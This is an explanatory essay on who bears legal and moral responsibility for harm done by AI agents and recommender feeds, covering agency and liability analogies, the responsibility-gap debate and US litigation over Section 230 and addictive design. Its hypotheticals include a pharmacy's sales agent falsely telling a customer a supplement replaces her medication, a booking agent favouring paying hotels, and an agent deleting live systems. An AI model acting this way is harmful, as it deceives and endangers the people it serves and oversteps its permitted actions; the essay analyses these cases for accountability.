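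Human agents also owe their principals loyalty. For example, they may not take a payment from the other side of a deal without the principal's consent. Desai and Riedl argue that courts should not apply these duties directly to software, since incentives and penalties do not work on it as they do on people. They instead use agency law to identify harms that engineering should prevent. One way to do this is through the API (application programming interface), the channel through which one program makes requests of another. A shop could set its API to reject any order above a certain size, whatever a customer's AI agent requests.

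Desai and Riedl also find that computer science has no equivalent of the duty of loyalty, and want developers to include it when training AI agents. A booking agent without it might favour hotels that pay its developer. These measures could prevent many harms but do not determine who pays for those that still occur.

### An animal

An animal can act on its own without being to blame, and without its keeper having chosen what it did. If it bites someone, the victim sues the keeper rather than the animal, because the law treats the animal as property. Mukherjee and Chang cite this rule to explain why nobody can sue an AI system either.

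American law traditionally holds the keeper of a tiger liable for the harm it does even if he took every precaution. The keeper of a dog faces this strict liability only if he knew, or had reason to know, that the dog was unusually dangerous. A legislature could apply the tiger rule to untested AI agents and the dog rule to proven ones.

A dog's keeper gets to know one animal over several years, while a platform keeps retraining its feed, so the feed's good behaviour last month is weaker evidence of how it will behave this month. A dog's first bite injures one person and alerts the keeper, but a faulty update can reach millions of people before anyone notices.

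Animals also have aims of their own. A dog that bites the postman is usually acting against its owner's wishes, and the owner is at fault for failing to restrain it. But a recommendation feed that keeps a teenager awake until 2 a.m. may be doing what its owner trained it to do. In such cases the owner's fault is often the choice of objective, which a rule about restraint barely addresses.

### A Roman slave

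Roman law on slaves is a closer match for AI agents that buy and sell. A slave had no legal personality but could run a business using a *peculium*, a fund or property his master gave him to manage. Creditors sued the master, and according to Mukherjee and Chang, the amount they could recover depended on what the master had authorised. For dealings connected with the fund, the *actio de peculio* limited the master's liability to the fund's value. If the slave had acted on the master's orders, the *actio quod iussu* made the master liable in full.

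If a slave managed a fund of 1,000 coins and owed a wine merchant 1,500, the merchant could recover at most 1,000 from the master. If the master had ordered the purchase, the merchant could recover all 1,500. The owner of an automated purchasing agent could similarly give it a budget and tell suppliers the limit.

The scheme requires a clear difference between ordering an act and permitting it. That difference is clear for an order to buy wine but not for an instruction to raise watch time. In the example of the two clips, someone could argue either that the engineers ordered the change in the user's tastes, since it followed from the objective, or that they did not, since none of them had thought of it.

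The limit on liability is also unfair to people who never agreed to it. The merchant could ask about the fund before giving credit, but a child who falls ill after watching a feed made no bargain with anyone, and the platform would have a strong reason to keep the fund small. The Roman rules also relied on the slave being a person who could understand an order, and slavery gravely wronged that person. At most, the comparison offers a way to divide losses.

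### A company

The law can treat something as a person without assuming that it has a mind, as it does with companies. The US Supreme Court called the corporation "an artificial being" in 1819 and upheld criminal liability for corporations in 1909. Only legal persons can sign contracts or file lawsuits, according to Local News Matters. People use companies to pool their assets and limit what they personally owe to outsiders, since the usual rule is that the company pays from its own assets.

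In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a similar status for machines. One option was to make the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for repairing any damage they cause. The Parliament reasoned that the more autonomous robots are, the less anyone can regard them as simple tools of a manufacturer, owner or user. Mejia (2025), in *Persona Ex Machina*, similarly argues that the more independent a machine is, the harder it is to attribute its actions to its owners and users, while the machine itself cannot be held liable under ordinary rules because it is not a person. Desai and Riedl cite a more ambitious proposal by Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, who expect artificial general intelligence soon and think society should then treat such software as it treats humans.

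In 2017, Bryson and two legal scholars, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, responded to the European proposal. They accepted that a legislature could make a machine a legal person. Legal personality is a useful fiction, a set of rights and duties that lawmakers can assign separately, and New Zealand has granted it to a river. They objected to what would happen when a victim tried to collect damages.

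A group of states set up the International Tin Council and used it to try to corner the world tin market. The Council borrowed heavily and became insolvent when the price of tin collapsed. Its creditors could not recover their money from the Council, and the English courts would not make the member states pay, because the creditors' contracts were with the Council alone. If the law recognised automated systems as "electronic persons", a firm could escape liability in the same way by assigning risky work to one and leaving it with no money.

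Courts can hold a company's owners liable for what it does, but they rarely do. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant add that an advanced robot may have nobody giving it instructions. When a human wrongdoer cannot pay, a court can still order him to apologise or send him to prison, and neither would work on a machine. They concede that careful planning might produce a way to hold machines to account, but see no moral need to try, since people have no duty to build machines with moral rights.

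Their argument is more convincing for present systems. Mejia is right that autonomy makes a machine harder to predict, but employees are harder to predict than any feed, and the law still holds employers liable for them. To help ensure that victims are paid, a government can require owners to insure their systems, as many do for cars, without making the systems legal persons. The case for personhood would be stronger for a system with no identifiable owner or with interests of its own. Mukherjee and Chang cite statutes in Idaho (2022) and Utah (2024) that deny legal personhood to AI.

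### A market or a bureaucracy

The other comparisons all treat the system as a single thing. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues think this is a mistake, at least for the large models behind chatbots. They argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025) that such models resemble markets and bureaucracies more than individual agents.

A market price condenses what many buyers and sellers know and want into one number, and government statistics do something similar for a population. Both leave out a lot, but they allow strangers to coordinate. A large model summarises a huge body of human writing in a comparable way, and can also rearrange it. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot to help with a cover letter is really dealing with thousands of earlier job applicants and the workers who rated the model's answers. People imagine a single agent because large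 social systems are hard to think about in any other way.

The account suits feeds in some respects. A recommender's scores also condense the behaviour of millions of people, and what they leave out can be dangerous. Farrell and colleagues recall that central banks managed the economy through a few variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where the instabilities behind the 2008 crisis were building. A platform that tracks only viewing time could similarly miss a problem. The remedy is also to build institutions rather than to blame someone. Societies dealt with the failures of print and markets through libel law, deposit insurance and securities regulators, which people had to work hard to get.

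A recommendation feed has an owner who chooses its objective and can switch it off. The market for wheat has no such owner, so comparing a feed to a market risks excusing the one party with decision authority. A feed also differs from a bureaucracy, where an investigator can at least ask which official signed a decision, because no official approves the clips that a feed's formula selects.

AI agents raise a further difficulty. Farrell and colleagues acknowledged that future systems might be more like intelligent agents. Mukherjee and Chang report that by 2026 leading AI companies offered developer tools that could set a team of software agents to work from a single instruction. Farrell and one of those colleagues, Shalizi, still maintain in *AI as Social Technology* (2026) that it is a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They may be right about motivation,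 but an AI agent can make a mistake, such as booking the wrong flight, without having motives of its own.

### One case under six rules

Suppose a pharmacy chain rents an AI agent from a developer, puts it on its website and instructs it to increase sales. A customer asks about her blood-pressure tablets. The agent tells her a herbal supplement works just as well and sells her a year's supply. She stops taking the tablets and has a stroke.

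| Comparison | Who answers | Result for the customer | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | The operator, or the maker if the tool is defective | The pharmacy pays, or the developer if the bad advice counts as a defect | Neither firm chose the advice |
| Employee | The employer, for acts within the scope of employment | The pharmacy pays | Software cannot consent or owe loyalty |
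| Animal | The keeper | The pharmacy or the developer pays, depending on which is the keeper | The agent was pursuing the goal it was given |
| Roman slave | The master, up to the value of the fund or in full for acts he ordered | The pharmacy pays an amount that depends on whether "increase sales" was an order to do this | An objective does not separate ordered acts from permitted ones |
| Company | The entity itself, from its own assets | The software owes her money but has none | Software has no assets |
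| Market or bureaucracy | No individual; institutions correct the system | Regulators may change the rules, but she gets nothing | The system has an owner who sets its goal |

The pharmacy appears in four of the six rows, but this agreement is weaker than it looks because it assumes that the pharmacy is the operator, employer, keeper or master. The pharmacy would argue that these descriptions fit the developer better, since the developer trained the model, may run it on its own servers and could change its behaviour overnight. A comparison provides a rule for whoever fills a certain role, but the two firms would be disputing in court which of them fills it.

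In ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, the software executive Jerry Caviston says that the organisation deploying an agent must be accountable for how it is used, although a provider may share responsibility for a defect. This is reasonable for decisions that only the pharmacy made, such as letting the agent sell supplements without a pharmacist's approval, but less reasonable for those that only the developer made, such as training the model on unreliable medical advice.

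Dalley's principle, that people should not escape the consequences of their choices by acting through others, is more useful here than any of the six comparisons because it focuses on what each firm chose. A court would still have to decide how much each choice contributed to the harm. A legislature could avoid that inquiry with a statute making deployers pay, whatever their software is compared to. But a statute can only assign liability. If the manager who wrote "increase sales" could not have foreseen that the software would give medical advice, and the developer's engineers had tested the model carefully, the customer could win full compensation from a company in which nobody deserves blame.

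## Is anyone responsible for an outcome that no one chose?

Suppose a parcel company rents routing software from a developer and sets it to maximise the number of parcels delivered per hour. The software keeps learning from the vans' GPS records. During roadworks on the main road, it learns that a narrow street past a primary school saves two minutes, and it starts sending about forty vans a day that way, many of them while children are arriving. In the fourth week, a van hits an eight-year-old girl who runs out between parked cars. The driver was paying attention and driving below the speed limit. Nobody at either company chose the street, and none of the managers knew the vans were using it.

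Like the pharmacy's customer, the girl's parents may get compensation even if nobody was at fault. They may also want to know who is to blame, but perhaps nobody is.

### Matthias's argument

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines are bound to produce such cases. He began with the ordinary rule for tools, which he thinks is fair because it holds whoever had control responsible. A user knows what a candle will do from its instructions, whether written or commonly understood, so she can decide what happens and is to blame if she burns down her house. If the candle explodes, she had no such control, so the maker is responsible.

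His argument that the rule fails for learning machines has four steps, though he largely takes the third for granted:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and was able to choose a different action in the light of them.
2. When a machine keeps learning in use, its makers and operators can neither predict nor prevent some of the things it does.
3. The machine itself is not responsible.
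4. So no one is responsible for those outcomes.

Most of the paper supports the claim about prediction and control. A programmer who writes every line of a program can inspect and correct it. A neural network stores what it has learned in many numerical weights, so engineers can test how it behaves but cannot look up what it has or hasn't learned. With reinforcement learning, trial and error can also continue while the machine is in use, which makes some errors unavoidable. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the best possible average, but that proof would not settle who is responsible for the executive's wait.

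The routing software is like the lift. The developer wrote a method for learning routes, and the turn into the school street came from roadworks and tracking data that did not exist when the company rented the software. The argument would be weaker if the developer updated the software in batches and left it unchanged in between, because someone could test each version before any van followed it, though the testers would still have to think of checking for schools.

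Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up learning machines, so he wanted morality and the law to find a way to deal with the responsibility gap. He mostly treated moral and legal responsibility together. But legal liability does not always require control or foresight, so his premise that responsibility requires them is much more plausible for blame than for liability.

### Weapons and the wish to punish

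Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. According to Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Sparrow holds that just war principles require a morally responsible agent to make decisions to kill, and that highly autonomous weapons undermine this requirement. This extra premise makes the gap a reason not to use the weapons at all. No comparable principle requires a culprit for every road accident, so Sparrow's conclusion does not extend to parcel vans without further argument.

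Danaher is concerned with punishment. When someone suffers harm, people look for a wrongdoer who deserves to suffer for it. As machines take over more activities, they will cause more harm, but they probably lack the mental capacities that blame requires. Their makers often neither intended the harm nor recklessly ignored the risk, and any blame they deserve is spread thinly across large teams. People will therefore want to punish someone when no one deserves it, which Danaher calls a retribution gap.

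Danaher's evidence includes experiments in which people punished those who broke a group's norms even when doing so left them worse off. He also cites Carlsmith and Darley's finding that people set punishments according to how blameworthy the offender was. After the 2008 financial crisis, many people were not satisfied with fines for banks and wanted individual bankers punished. This evidence concerns people and companies, and Danaher only suspects that the public would be similarly dissatisfied with punishing the makers of a machine.

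Someone who believes in punishing only the deserving could reply that nothing is missing, since no deserving person has escaped punishment. Danaher accepts this, but thinks the unmet demand for punishment is dangerous because it encourages people to find a scapegoat. In the routing case, the scapegoat would probably be the driver, the only person the parents saw. Insurance could provide the missing compensation, but not a person who deserves punishment.

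### Blame for deploying or supervising

Some critics argue that the makers and operators did have the relevant foresight. They could not predict the particular accident, but they may have known that they were using something unpredictable. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) think a military commander can be culpable if he sends a system he knows is unpredictable on a mission in which it unlawfully kills civilians. They think the same of a car company's manager who puts a vehicle on the road knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict what it will do. They are less sure about the developers of such systems, who have less say over their release.

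Matthias anticipated this reply. He conceded in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without a proper warning, but called this a different point and added that there might have been no safe alternative.

The point is less separate than he suggests, because blame does not usually require exact foresight. Someone who leaves a well uncovered can be blamed for a child's fall without having known which child would fall in. Similarly, the parcel company's managers did not need to foresee that vans would use this street. With a few minutes' thought, they would have realised that software rewarded only for speed would find short cuts, and that some short cuts pass schools. They could have barred those streets at the start and end of the school day, which would have delayed each van by a few minutes.

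Danaher objects that it is unfair to call people reckless just for making an autonomous machine, since we do not treat the makers of other useful devices this way. His objection is convincing when they have been careful. Suppose the company had barred every street with a school on the official map, and the girl was going to a holiday club that had opened in a church hall the day before. Blaming the managers would amount to blaming them for using routing software at all. Culpable deployment therefore explains who is to blame only when the deployer was careless.

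The philosopher Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that robots such as self-driving cars act under human supervision or in collaboration with people. To determine who is responsible, he asks who can start or stop the machine, whose preferences it follows, and who understands in broad terms how it works. On this view, a person can have enough control to be responsible without choosing each of the machine's movements, much as a manager can be responsible for work she does not do herself.

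The dispatch manager is the obvious supervisor in the routing case, since she could stop the software and it was optimising for her targets. But her screen might have shown only the number of parcels delivered per hour, which had gone up. Like Wiener's operator, she would then have been able to switch the system off but had no sign that she should. In that case, responsibility would shift towards whoever decided what her screen showed, even if that person never supervised a van.

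Danaher considers a related proposal, modelled on military command, that senior managers take responsibility for whatever their company's machines do. Announcing the rule in advance would make it fairer and encourage companies to build in safeguards. He thinks the rule might fill the retribution gap, but warns that such rules sometimes conflict with people's intuitions.

People can also take on responsibility voluntarily. In *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) propose "shared responsibilization" for medical AI that nobody can fully explain. The people involved would accept some responsibility for errors that are not, strictly speaking, their fault. The parcel company's managers could do this by visiting the parents and promising to change the routes. However, this depends on their willingness, and a company that expects a lawsuit has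 a reason not to admit any responsibility.

### Answering without being at fault

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that some responsibility does not require control and foresight. He starts from an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Kiener argues that the driver is morally answerable for the death because he caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if he did not break that obligation. The child's parents are entitled to ask him what happened, and it would be callous of him to reply that the death had nothing to do with him. A short answer may be enough, such as that he took every care and could not stop in time.

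The philosopher David Shoemaker disagrees. He thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and the accident does not reflect the driver's judgement. Kiener's view fits better with how we expect a decent person to behave afterwards, although we might also explain that behaviour by saying that the driver should show sympathy.

Kiener then considers accidents with several causes. In one example, Carol designs a self-driving car that speeds up when its sensors detect a clear road, but the software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fits tyres that save fuel but grip poorly on wet surfaces. The car speeds up in fog, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are each answerable for it, and that adding more contributors would not excuse either of them. He concludes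 that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, and that the difficulty is dealing with so many answerable people.

In the routing case, the driver, the dispatch manager and the developer's engineers would all owe the parents an answer. This is a gain for the parents, but it does not refute Matthias's argument about blame, since Kiener accepts that people can avoid blame by showing that they took due care. The parents may also learn little from these answers, because a dozen people could truthfully say they had done their jobs properly while none of them could explain why the vans were in that street.

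### Accidents without a culprit

Harm could be nobody's fault even before machines could learn. In one of Matthias's examples, a NASA technician steering a Mars rover from Earth loses it in a hole because a sandstorm blocks the view and radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss.

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard argues more generally that technology has not created a responsibility gap. In his view, responsibility is a flexible practice that people can extend to new technologies. Among writers who think there is a gap, some want to halt the development of AI because of it and others hope to bridge it.

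Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that AI will sometimes cause harm for which nobody is culpable. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, Simpson and Müller compare this to the collapse of a bridge whose builders took all reasonable precautions. They think society can accept such harms if the technology reduces the total risk, keeps the risk to each person as low as possible, and fails as rarely as engineers can manage.

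When no one is to blame for an injury, whether that is a gap in responsibility or the injury is just an accident depends on whether someone ought to be responsible. The church-hall version of the routing case looks like an accident, at least if the company took every reasonable precaution. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that nobody has settled what reasonable care means for learning systems, whereas engineers have for bridges. If engineers alone set the standard, they may honestly believe they have met it when the public would disagree. Courts faced a similar problem in medical negligence cases and have been moving away from relying only on doctors' opinions of other doctors' work.

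Danaher later argued in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some responsibility gaps are welcome. When every option would wrong someone, delegating the choice to a machine can spare a person the burden of making it. This might apply to a hospital with too few ventilators, but it does not apply to the parcel company, which only had to choose between two minutes of driving time and the safety of children.

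### The machine or the company as the culprit

Christian List questions the assumption that a machine cannot be responsible. He compares AI systems with group agents, such as companies and states, which can pursue goals and make decisions as organisations. In his view, a group can be responsible if it faces morally significant choices, can make moral judgements about them, and controls what it does. An AI system that met the same conditions could be responsible too.

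The routing software does not meet these conditions, because it cannot consider whether a child's safety matters more than two minutes. But the parcel company might. Its board can compare safety with speed, adopt a rule about schools and order the staff to apply it. The company could then deserve blame for having no such rule, even if no employee had the job of proposing one. This would answer Matthias's argument in many commercial cases, if a company can deserve blame over and above the people in it. It would help less with the retribution gap if people remain dissatisfied when only the company is punished.

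### Four kinds of gap

These writers partly disagree because they use "responsibility" for different things. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four gaps:

- **Culpability:** nobody deserves blame for a harm. This is the gap Matthias described.
- **Moral accountability:** people cannot explain their actions to one another, as when a doctor cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis that software produced.
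- **Public accountability:** citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body. Some US states used private contractors' software to allocate welfare benefits, and the contractors were unable or unwilling to explain its mistakes.
- **Active responsibility:** the people who build or use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

For the public gap, suppose that the city council had hired the parcel company to deliver its mail.

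| Gap | In the routing case | Replies that help | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Nobody chose the street or knew about it | Blaming careless deployers, supervisors or the company itself | Careful deployers who are unlucky |
| Moral accountability | The manager cannot tell the parents why the vans were there | Kiener's duty to answer | People may owe an answer that they do not have |
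| Public accountability | The council cannot explain the routes because the developer keeps its methods secret | Kiener's duty gives residents a moral claim | They have no forum in which to press it |
| Active responsibility | Nobody thought it was their job to ask about schools | The prospect of blame gives managers a reason to ask | Careless choices that happen to harm nobody |

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want designers to address all four gaps together through what they call "meaningful human control", which has two conditions. Tracking requires the whole arrangement of people and software to respond to the relevant human reasons. Tracing requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand what it can and cannot do, and to know that others may legitimately hold her responsible for its behaviour.

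The parcel company failed both conditions, since the children's safety had no effect on the routes and nobody had been ready to answer for those routes. Before the first van left, it could have met both by appointing someone with the knowledge and authority to bar streets. The proposal is therefore more useful for preventing gaps than for assigning blame after an accident, although it does identify a possible culprit, the executive who could have made this appointment and did not. The proposal would also achieve little if the company appointed someone to take the blame without giving her real control.

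### Gaps that people make

In the church-hall case, everyone took care and the investigators found no one to blame. People can also create a gap in responsibility by organising work so that nobody has to answer for the result.

Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 essay *Accountability in a Computerized Society* describes two ways that computers can obscure who is responsible for an outcome. The first is the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a computer system that each can regard their own part as too small or remote to deserve blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies and corporations had this problem long before AI. The second is treating the computer as a scapegoat. Because it played a part in the decision, people blame it and stop looking for the humans behind it.

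In *The Unaccountability Machine*, Dan Davies uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement in which no one can be made to answer for a decision. For example, an airline passenger who loses her seat on an overbooked flight complains to gate staff, who cannot change the overbooking policy, while the managers who wrote the policy never hear from her. Davies argues that people can be accountable for a decision only to the extent that they can change it.

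With a few changes, the routing case would become an accountability sink. Suppose two drivers noticed the children in the first week, but their app had no button for blocking a street, docked their pay if they left the route, and sent their reports to a mailbox that nobody read. Suppose also that the parcel company's contract made the developer responsible for route quality, while the developer's terms made the parcel company responsible for how it used the routes.

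The accident is the same, but Matthias's argument no longer applies. People in the company knew about the danger, and others had the power to remove it. The managers who approved the pay rule and left the mailbox unread never chose the street, but they are to blame for separating the people who knew from the people who could act. They need not have intended to escape responsibility. One may have wanted to stop drivers wasting fuel, and another may have wanted to save money on staff.

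Language can also help create a gap in responsibility. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, point out that engineers use "autonomous" for software that runs without a prompt at every step, while moral philosophers who follow Kant use it for a rational being's capacity to give itself moral law. When an AI agent deletes a company's live systems, it acts with permissions that a person set, after training that people designed. Calling the deletion "autonomous behaviour" sounds like an explanation and discourages people from asking about those choices. Medsker and Virmani are right that people always make such choices, but this does not show that those people could have foreseen the result.

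A product's design can also affect who gets the blame. Danaher cites a 2006 study by Kim and Hinds, who found that people held a delivery robot more responsible when it had more autonomy, and less responsible when it explained its actions. He worries that companies could exploit these reactions by building machines that draw blame away from the company.

Under Mukherjee and Chang's framework, by contrast, a system's behaviour helps trace blame back to people, and its predictions serve as a proxy for foresight. If the routing software had been predicting a daily slowdown outside the school at a quarter to nine, the company's own data would have contained a sign of the morning crowd, and a court could ask why nobody acted on it. To find out whether their daughter's injury was an accident or the result of such an arrangement, the parents would need the software's logs, the contracts and the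 drivers' reports, all of which the two companies hold.

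## Can a platform call its recommender a passive tool?

The parents in the routing case could sue and ask a judge to order the companies to hand over their records. In the United States, people who blame a social media feed for an injury have often lost before getting that far, because judges dismissed their claims under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Platforms won some of these cases by describing the recommender as neutral machinery that treats all content alike. When governments try to regulate feeds, the same companies describe them as editorial expression, which the First Amendment protects.

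### What Section 230 covers

In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory post, because it moderated its message boards and so acted as a publisher. The ruling made it safer for a service to moderate nothing. Congress responded with Section 230, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user libels a shopkeeper on Facebook, the shopkeeper can sue the user but not Facebook.

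The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) sets out the usual three-part test. The defence succeeds if the defendant runs an interactive computer service, another party provided the information at issue, and the claim treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of that information.

A platform easily meets the first condition, but a recommender complicates the other two. A user made the clip, but the platform's software showed it to this particular viewer. Section 230 covers the choice of viewer if that choice is part of publishing the clip, but if it is the platform's own conduct or speech, the platform may have to defend it like any other conduct.

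### The neutral-tool argument

In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), American victims of Hamas attacks in Israel and their families argued that Facebook had helped Hamas because its algorithms showed Hamas material to people likely to be interested and suggested new contacts to them. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, ruled for Facebook. The majority reasoned that publishers have always decided where content appears and who sees it, and that these are still publishers' decisions when they are automated. It also made the neutral-tool argument, that Facebook had not helped to create the content because its algorithms passed on users' posts unaltered and matched them to readers by the same criteria whatever the subject.

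Chief Judge Robert Katzmann dissented in part. He imagined an acquaintance who calls an author, says he has read everything she has written, and recommends another writer she would get along with. He sends her the other writer's photograph, contact details and works, and later calls back with more names. Katzmann wrote that we might call this man a matchmaker, but not the publisher of the other writers' books. He thought that Facebook's suggestions similarly conveyed Facebook's own message and built new social networks. He would have let claims about those suggestions proceed, while still protecting Facebook from claims based only on its hosting of Hamas's posts.

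The majority was right that Facebook's rule did not single out Hamas, but a rule that applies to all content can still predictably favour some of it. Twitter's formula scored every post in the same way and still favoured those that provoked replies. The routing software caused a problem because it treated the street past the school like any other street. Uniform treatment is good evidence that a company did not intend to help a particular group, but it does little to show that the company made no choice.

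Intent was central to *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Relatives of a man killed in an ISIS attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding and abetting terrorism. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the companies. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that their algorithms were "agnostic as to the nature of the content" and that matching some ISIS videos with interested users did not turn passive assistance into active abetting.

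Platforms can easily read too much into this passage. The statute made the companies liable only if they had knowingly given substantial help to a terrorist act. The justices did not decide the case under Section 230, which they also declined to interpret in a companion case, *Gonzalez v. Google*. In a negligence case, a plaintiff only has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, and using a recommender that promotes content without regard to what it is may be the failure she alleges.

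### Recommendations as the platform's own speech

TikTok's main feed showed a ten-year-old girl, Nylah Anderson, a video of the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. She tried it and died. A trial judge cited Section 230 in dismissing her mother's lawsuit, but in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) the Third Circuit, the appeals court in Philadelphia, revived part of it.

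The judges relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, decided eight weeks earlier, in which the Supreme Court said that a platform engages in protected expression when it selects and arranges other people's speech according to its own standards. The Third Circuit concluded that such a selection must also be the platform's own speech under Section 230, which protects platforms only for information that someone else provided. The court suggested that the result might have been different if Nylah had searched for the video, since TikTok would then have looked more like a store of other people's content.

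*Moody* supports this conclusion less firmly than the Third Circuit assumed. The justices said they were not addressing feeds that respond solely to users' online behaviour and apply no content standards. The Third Circuit answered that TikTok's feed also drew on a user's age, demographics and other data. But a platform can use a child's age simply to predict what she will watch, without judging what is worth showing.

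A few months later, in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the Fourth Circuit reached the opposite result. The plaintiff's father, the pastor Clementa Pinckney, was one of nine people Dylann Roof murdered at a Charleston church in 2015. She argued that Facebook was a defective product whose algorithm had helped to radicalise Roof. The majority held that Section 230 barred her state-law claims. It reasoned that arranging other people's posts is an editorial function, much like a newspaper editor's choice of stories for the front page. It also found that she had not adequately connected Facebook's conduct to the murders.

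Both appeals courts regarded ranking as editorial. The Third Circuit treated a recommendation as the platform's own speech, which the immunity does not cover. The Fourth Circuit treated it as an act of publishing, so the platform in that case was immune even though its ranking was not passive.

### The Los Angeles verdict

Other plaintiffs have avoided the question of whose speech a recommendation is by suing over the product's design. They could cite *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, allowed a claim against Snapchat over a filter that displayed how fast a user was travelling. The plaintiffs argued that the filter, together with Snapchat's reward system, encouraged reckless driving, a claim that did not depend on anything a user had posted.

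In March 2026 this approach produced the first jury verdict holding social media companies responsible for harming a user's mental health through addictive design, according to *Platform Design Litigation Yields Historic Verdicts Against Meta and Google* (Batt, 2026). The plaintiff, K.G.M., started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She claimed that addiction to them had led to anxiety, depression and a distorted view of her body. The Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for negligent design and for failing to warn users of the risks.

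The Indian Express' *Social media addiction trial* (2026) explains that the judge, Carolyn Kuhl, directed jurors to consider how the companies structured their feeds and drew users back, not to assess particular posts. The companies blamed K.G.M.'s illness on her family circumstances and medical history. Under California law, though, she had to prove only that the platforms were a substantial factor in her illness, not the sole cause.

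The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for about 70% of the total and YouTube for the rest. It also found malice, which in California can mean consciously disregarding other people's safety. Internal documents presented at the trial indicated that the companies knew about risks to young users.

CBS News' *Social media addiction lawsuits against Meta and TikTok can proceed, court rules* reports that TikTok and Snap, which K.G.M. had also sued, settled before the trial. Meta and Google have challenged the outcome, according to IBTimes UK's *Federal Court Rejects Meta and TikTok Immunity*. The case was a bellwether, a trial that helps the parties in many similar lawsuits judge what their claims are worth. Its outcome does not bind other juries, and one person's medical history is weak evidence of how often feeds cause such illness.

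### The New Mexico case

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta over the safety of children on its platforms. The New Mexico Department of Justice says it deliberately sued Meta for the company's own conduct in designing and maintaining its products, and not as a publisher.

In March 2026, a jury deciding the consumer-protection claims found that Meta had misled the public about the safety of its platforms, and counted 75,000 violations. The judge had told jurors to base the number on how many people under 18 had used a platform because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or would not have used it if informed. At the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, the total was $375 million. A platform can incur this kind of liability even if its recommender is immune, because the liability arises from what the company said about its product.

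Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard the public nuisance claim without a jury. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right everyone shares, such as the right to use a road or fish in a river. Meta argued that a judge may order a polluting factory to stop its emissions but not to close. In his order of 6 August, Biedscheid accepted the comparison and treated the platforms as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its products, and psychological harm and sexual exploitation as the pollution.

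A matching rule that treats all users alike can expose children to exploitation. In an internal test in 2019, Meta found that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. Arturo Bejar, a former engineering director at the company, testified that the product was very good at connecting people with their interests, even when that interest was little girls. Recommending accounts similar to those a user already followed was enough to produce these matches, without a rule written for predators.

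Arvind Narayanan, an expert on social media algorithms, testified that Meta could have ranked content for educational goals, asked users more often what they valued, or measured value over longer periods. Biedscheid found that Meta had designed its features to maximise engagement and that these features harmed teenagers. He rejected the Section 230 defence because the state was suing over the effects of Meta's designs and features, not over third-party content.

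Biedscheid's findings on mental health rest on more disputed evidence. One of the state's experts estimated that 21% of 11- to 17-year-olds in New Mexico with a mental health concern would not have had it without social media. He based this on a 2023 state survey, adjusting for other factors it recorded, and a review of medical studies. A survey taken at one time cannot easily show whether heavy use makes teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers use their phones more, and the estimate covers all social media, not just Meta's. Meta's experts argued that research had not definitively established causation. Biedscheid thought they considered too little of the evidence, which also included longitudinal studies, experiments in which people cut down their use, and doctors' experience.

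He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment. The state's plan covered 15 years, but he allowed five, and reduced the sum further because other companies shared responsibility. Meta must also stop most push notifications to under-18s at night and during school hours, hide the number of likes from them by default, and limit them to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram, or about three hours a day. The limit would affect the heaviest users considerably, since the top 1% of New Mexico teenagers by time spent on Facebook use it for at least 290 minutes a day, or 145 hours over 30 days.

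### What the judge refused to order

Biedscheid granted no relief on the design of Meta's algorithms. He found the state's proposals too vague to measure and thought they would interfere with Meta's business as much as receivership would interfere with a factory's. He also thought they would probably violate Section 230 and the First Amendment because they would change how Meta displayed content. He declined to restrict infinite scroll and autoplay for similar reasons, adding that restricting only Meta could damage it while its competitors kept the same features. He thought notifications and like counts were much less connected to content.

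He did restrict one kind of recommendation by barring Meta from recommending an under-18's account to any adult not already connected to it. Like Katzmann, he evidently saw a difference between introducing people to each other and choosing what they read.

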